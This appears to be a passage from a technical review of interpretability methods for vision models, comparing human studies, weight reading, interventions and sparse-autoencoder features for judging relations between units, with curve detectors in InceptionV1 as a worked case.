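Colin and colleagues studied features from six vision transformers, with 377 participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks. In one task, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to fire. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, 80 for CLIP and DINOv3, and 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP. In another task, people described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured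 how well the description fitted the images and how much people agreed.

DINOv2 had the lowest scores for clicking and for agreement, yet participants were most confident about its features. Researchers who name relations between DINOv2 concepts by eye therefore have reason to distrust a description that only feels right. The same caution applies to studies that use ratings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 students judged how interpretable features and neurons were. Their judgments show whether the images seem to have something in common, but not whether a person can predict the next activation.

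The new tasks do not settle which kind of image is better. Colin and colleagues showed an optimised image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature fired together, so their results do not show how much each contributed. Showing each kind to a different group would separate their effects. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a task that tests more than the extremes of activation. Participants named a feature from five strongly activating photographs of birds, then predicted whether its activation would be low, medium or high in each of 16 regions of ten photographs, half of them random. The task took 25 minutes on average for two features, one for bare branches and one for water, so testing hundreds of features this way would take many hours of participants' time.

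### An experiment on pairs of units

In all these experiments, people predict how one unit at a time will respond. In an experiment on a relation, they would predict whether two units will both respond to a new and unusual image.

Participants could see reference images for the husky unit and the malamute unit, then predict whether a new picture strongly activates both units, only the husky unit, only the malamute unit or neither. One group would see photographs as references and another optimised images. A control group would see photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, as in the test by Colin and colleagues. The new pictures should not resemble either kind of reference too closely. They might include a husky pasted onto a beach, a snowy street without dogs, or a drawing of a malamute.

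Each of the four answers should be correct equally often, which makes chance accuracy 25 per cent. On ordinary photographs, two closely related units usually respond together or not at all, so in an unbalanced test a participant who never chose "only one" would score well without knowing how the units differ.

People could be accurate on single units and still be less accurate on pairs. If they judged each unit separately, with independent errors and the same accuracy as in the first experiment (92 per cent with photographs and 82 per cent with optimised images), they would be right about both units 85 per cent of the time with photographs and 67 per cent with optimised images. But the errors would probably not be independent. Someone who wrongly thinks the husky unit detects snow is likely to think the same of the malamute unit, and would expect both to respond to an empty snowy street.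 Photographs could therefore help people more than optimised images do on ordinary test pictures, but less on unusual ones.

No study described here includes such an experiment. Borowski and colleagues named combinations of units as a subject for future work, but the later studies covered only single units or features. Casper and colleagues asked their survey participants about planted triggers, not pairs of units. Even without participants, a researcher could run the new pictures through the network and check whether the correlation on photographs or the cross-response to optimised images better predicts which pairs of units respond together.

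## Checking a relation against the weights and by intervention

To establish that one unit influences another, researchers have to trace the connections between them, or change the first unit's activation inside the network and measure the effect on the second. Correlations on photographs and cross-responses to optimised images cannot establish influence, because they show only how units respond to pictures.

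### Ten curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units that respond to curves in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Together, the units cover nearly every orientation. The researchers used several kinds of evidence, each of which could catch errors that the others would miss. They did most of the detailed work on unit 379.

Unit 379 fires in about 11 per cent of cases across ImageNet. The researchers sampled pictures from its whole range of activations, including negative values before the rectifier. The highest activations came from curves at the unit's preferred orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or pictures without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away. This sampling could have revealed a second feature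 that excites the unit weakly, which a set of top images would miss. But many of the pictures that activated the unit most strongly were of clocks, so someone looking only at photographs might have concluded that it detects clocks.

Optimised images could reveal that mistake. They always showed curves, even when a term rewarding variety was added. For a given photograph, the researchers multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer, 3a, by its weight to unit 379. These products show which inputs account for the response, because the activation before the rectifier is a weighted sum of the inputs.

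Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the unit's activations, so that knowing them could not bias his labels. Pictures he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's expected activation over ImageNet. The study attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, partly because images made from the unit's inputs revealed faint curves he had missed. That check is not fully independent, because many of the unit's strongest inputs are themselves curve detectors, and an image made to excite them would tend to contain curves.

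The researchers drew curves with nothing else in the picture and varied their angle and curvature separately. Some drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, so the unit did not need other details, such as a clock's numerals. They also drew sharp angles to test whether the unit would respond to any shape with an edge at the right orientation. The response was strongest where the angle most resembled a curve, and it grew as the corner became rounder. One weakness was that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

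To compare the ten units, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one detector. As the photographs turned, that detector's activation fell and the next one's rose. This establishes that the units compute the same thing at different angles, a relation that neither a correlation nor a cross-response measures. A unit that only looked like a member of the family would not have become active when the photographs reached its angle.

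A correlation on photographs could easily misrepresent this family, because here too the result depends on whether activity is compared by image or by position. A clock face contains curves of every orientation, so clocks make all ten detectors correlate positively by image, but detectors for opposing curves will hardly ever be active at the same position.

### What the weights added

The layer before 3b has simpler curve detectors, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each detector in 3b. Olah and colleagues found that when the two units respond most to similar orientations, strong positive weights lie along the shape of a curve. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for a short stretch of curve at each point of the arc. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the arc are negative, which explains why opposing curves gave unit 379 its most negative activations.

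Unlike the pictures, the weights support a claim about influence. The weights could also have revealed a second set of inputs that would make the units fire for another reason. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, although they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. The grids are approximate, because they combine two successive convolutions and ignore a rectifier between them.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Circuits*, 2021) used their account of the weights to build artificial curve detectors by hand. On drawn curves, these approximated the natural detectors across a range of radii and orientations. This is a stricter test than checking whether a diagram of the weights looks plausible, because an account that left out something essential would probably have produced detectors that failed. The result shows that the algorithm they described is enough to detect drawn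 curves, but InceptionV1 may also detect them in other ways. A match on drawings also doesn't establish how well the hand-built detectors would work on the textures and colours of photographs.

Later work suggests that the list of relevant units may be incomplete. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, focusing on curve detectors, and found that at least some units researchers had been unable to interpret contribute to interpretable features. The full procedure is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, so nobody is likely to repeat every step for every pair of units in a network.

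### Suppression that photographs hide

In InceptionV1, the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other, but few photographs show heads facing both ways. A simplified example shows that a correlation can reveal little of such a connection.

Let unit A have an activation of 1 when a left-facing head is present and 0 otherwise. A later unit, B, receives an input R, which is 1 when a right-facing head is present and 0 otherwise. With a suppressing weight of −1 from A, unit B computes

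B = max(0, R − A).

In a collection of 50,000 photographs, 500 have a left-facing head and 500 have a right-facing one, and one photograph has both. Without the suppressing weight, B would equal R, and its correlation with A would be about −0.008. With the weight, B is 0 on the photograph with both heads, and the correlation is about −0.010. The weight changes the correlation by 0.002, about half of what chance alone would produce in a collection of this size. Almost all of the negative correlation arises because the two heads seldom appear together in the photographs.

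Optimised images also fail to reveal the connection if we record activations after the rectifier. The image optimised for A contains a left-facing head, and B's activation on it is 0 with or without the connection. Recording before the rectifier would reveal the connection, because B's value would be −1 with it and 0 without it.

Reading the weights shows the −1 directly. An image with both heads also shows it, because B falls from 1 to 0. One could make such an image by pasting a second head into a photograph or by optimising for both features at once.

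Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, looked for photographs that already do this. They first ask how a banana detector avoids responding to a duck's bill. In late layers, it helps little to look at the pictures that most lower a unit's activation, because they seem unrelated to the pictures that raise it. In an experiment, people learned to predict one set from the other for the first layer but not for later ones.

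They instead multiply the activation of each earlier unit by the later unit's sensitivity to it, and add up the positive and negative products separately. If the positive products for a photograph sum to +6 and the negative products to −6.5, the total is −0.5. The later unit is inactive, as it would be for a photograph of a blank wall, but only because strong inhibition cancels strong excitation. For curve detector 379, some photographs with this pattern contained a preferred curve in one place and an opposing curve in another. Others were harder to interpret because the excitation and inhibition came from the same place.

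The method relies on the products adding up to roughly the unit's activation. Hamblin and colleagues found that, for class outputs, this held well when they started from most hidden layers but poorly when they started from pixels.

A strong negative product can also mislead. Through superposition, networks can represent more features than they have units by letting features share units. Olah and colleagues describe a car feature in InceptionV1 that the network spreads over units that mainly detect dogs. A later dog unit would then receive unwanted excitation from any car, and might need negative weights to cancel it. A photograph of a car could give +4 and −4 even though the car is unrelated to the dog feature. Hamblin and colleagues warn that this looks the same as a meaningful conflict between two features.

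### Changing one unit and measuring another

A researcher can test whether unit A influences unit B, which must be in a later layer, by intervening on A, without reading the weights. They first run a set of photographs through the network and record B's activation. They then run the same photographs again, but replace A's activation with another value before the later layers are computed. The pixels and the other units in A's layer stay the same, so any change in B comes from A.

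Almost any disturbance changes later activations slightly, so the experiment needs a control. Suppose B averages 4.0 on the photographs and falls to 2.5 when the researcher sets A to zero. The fall is specific to A if equally large changes to other units in A's layer leave B at about 3.9, but not if they also lower B to 2.5.

The choice of photographs matters as much as the control. Setting the left-facing unit to zero changes nothing on photographs without a left-facing head, because the unit is already at zero. Raising it changes nothing where B is at zero, because further inhibition cannot push the rectifier's output any lower. A researcher can find the suppression by using photographs of right-facing heads and raising the left-facing unit to the level it normally has on left-facing ones.

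A larger increase in a unit's activation makes its effects easier to detect, but may produce an effect that never occurs in use. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, A − 5), and A never exceeds 3 on photographs. Raising A to 10 gives the later unit an activation of 5, which seems to show that A influences it. But on photographs, the later unit is always at 0. Optimised images have the same weakness when they push a unit far beyond its usual range.

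Keeping A within its natural range reduces the problem but does not remove it. An activation of 3 may be normal for A but abnormal in combination with the other units' activations, for example when the left-facing unit is active but no unit for left-facing snouts is. Such combinations are unavoidable in tests of suppression between features that rarely occur together. Increasing A in several small steps is more informative than making one large increase, because it shows whether B changes steadily or only beyond some threshold.

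A weight gives the sign and strength of the direct connection between two units, while an intervention measures the total effect of one on the other, including effects that pass through other units. The two can differ in sign if unit A excites unit B directly but also excites a third unit that inhibits B.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Co-activation maps of sparse-autoencoder features, such as the one for DINOv2, relate features in the same layer. Two features on the same token of the same layer cannot influence each other, for the same reason that the husky and malamute logits cannot, but an experiment can seem to show that they do. Researchers raise feature A by adding its direction to the layer's activations. If they then pass the result through the autoencoder again, feature B may also change, because the autoencoder computes B from an overlapping direction. With an overlap of 0.3,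 adding 2 units of A raises B's input by 0.6 before the network computes anything further. Researchers have to measure B in a later layer to test influence.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed features of two recent vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and turned the altered activations back into pictures. If a feature has activation z on a patch and direction w, the method adds

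(γ − 1) · z · w

to the patch's activations. With γ = 1 nothing changes, with γ = 0 the feature disappears, and with γ = 3 an activation of 2 adds 4w. The researchers changed only the patches that carried most of the feature's activation. The altered patches then passed through the encoder's last layer, and a separately trained decoder produced an image.

In one example, two features were active on nearly the same birds and the same regions. The reconstructed images showed that one feature controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was. Co-activation on the same patches was therefore poor evidence that the features meant the same thing.

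To see whether this helps in general, Gu and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more strongly. They tested 1,000 features with five pairs each. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for DINOv3. NABirds and CUB are datasets of bird photographs.

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
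|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same, with interventions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, with interventions | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Interventions raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on the birds and cars but lowered it on ImageNet. With SigLIP 2, they added 0.4 to 2.8 points on all four datasets. If each score is based on 5,000 pairs, its standard error is about 0.6 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. Photographs that hardly activated the feature helped more than interventions did on every dataset and with both models. Some of what the reconstructed images show may also come from the decoder rather than the feature, because the decoder has to produce images from activations that no photograph produced.

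A second experiment by Gu and colleagues comes closer to measuring influence between features. Vision transformers usually have a class token, which gathers information from all the patches. For a feature of this token, the researchers looked for contributing patch features one layer earlier. They scored each patch feature by multiplying its activation by the class-token feature's sensitivity to it and summing the absolute values over the relevant patches. They then changed the patches along a combination of the highest-scoring features' directions. This gave more consistent responses in the class-token feature than following its full gradient.

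The contributing patch features could have quite different activation patterns, so features can act together on a later feature even when a co-activation map would not group them. However, the intervention changed several patch features at once, so it did not measure the influence of any one of them. The score also omits features that are absent from the image, because their activation is zero. It would therefore miss a strong suppressor that was not in the photograph.

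Other recent work intervenes on features or on the input. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes suppressing features to test hypotheses about a model. Han and colleagues instead inserted patches into the input. Their method outperformed simply choosing the most active patches across the layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14, and did so modestly even for features that seemed purely local. But inserting patches does not show which earlier features carry the influence.

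*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses that gap. It argues that ordinary sparse autoencoders do not clearly expose causal relations between features, because they are trained only to reconstruct activations. A transcoder is instead trained to approximate the computation of an MLP, one of the transformer's processing blocks, using sparse features. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder lets researchers trace contributions from feature to feature across layers. The study then uses interventions and steering to check the circuits it finds. These checks matter because a transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces, so a connection in the replacement network might not exist in the original.

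None of these studies tests whether changing one feature changes another that often activates with it. Such a test could use pairs of features, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer, with high co-activation in some pairs and low in others. Raising the earlier feature's activation within its natural range would show whether co-activation predicts the size of the effect on the later feature.

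### Distant layers and different images

Reading weights becomes harder when several layers separate two units. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) multiply the weights of successive layers together and ignore the nonlinear steps between them. This can reveal a simple pattern that no single layer shows, but it can also hide a strong influence.

Their example is unit 345 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, which detects boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas. In a simplified version, let l and r be the amounts of fine detail on the left and right. One intermediate unit computes max(0, l − r), another computes max(0, r − l), and the boundary unit adds them. If we ignore the rectifiers, the combined weight from l to the boundary unit is 1 − 1 = 0, as if detail on the left had no influence. But raising l by 1 increases the boundary unit's activation from 2 to 3 when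 l = 3 and r = 1, and lowers it from 2 to 1 when l = 1 and r = 3.

Voss and colleagues suggest looking at the sensitivity on a particular image, or at the greatest sensitivity that any image can produce. With either measure, each unit still has a long tail of small weights, too many to inspect, and the researchers do not know how much of the computation depends on them. Transformers add a further difficulty because attention computes the strength of the connection between two patches from the image, so no fixed weight links a feature on one patch to a later feature on another.

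The boundary unit also shows why an intervention on one set of images may not predict the result on another. Raising l would excite the unit on photographs with sharp subjects on the left and blurred backgrounds on the right, but inhibit it on their mirror images. The average effect over both sets would be zero. Reporting the effect on each image as well as the average would reveal the two cases, if the collection contains both.
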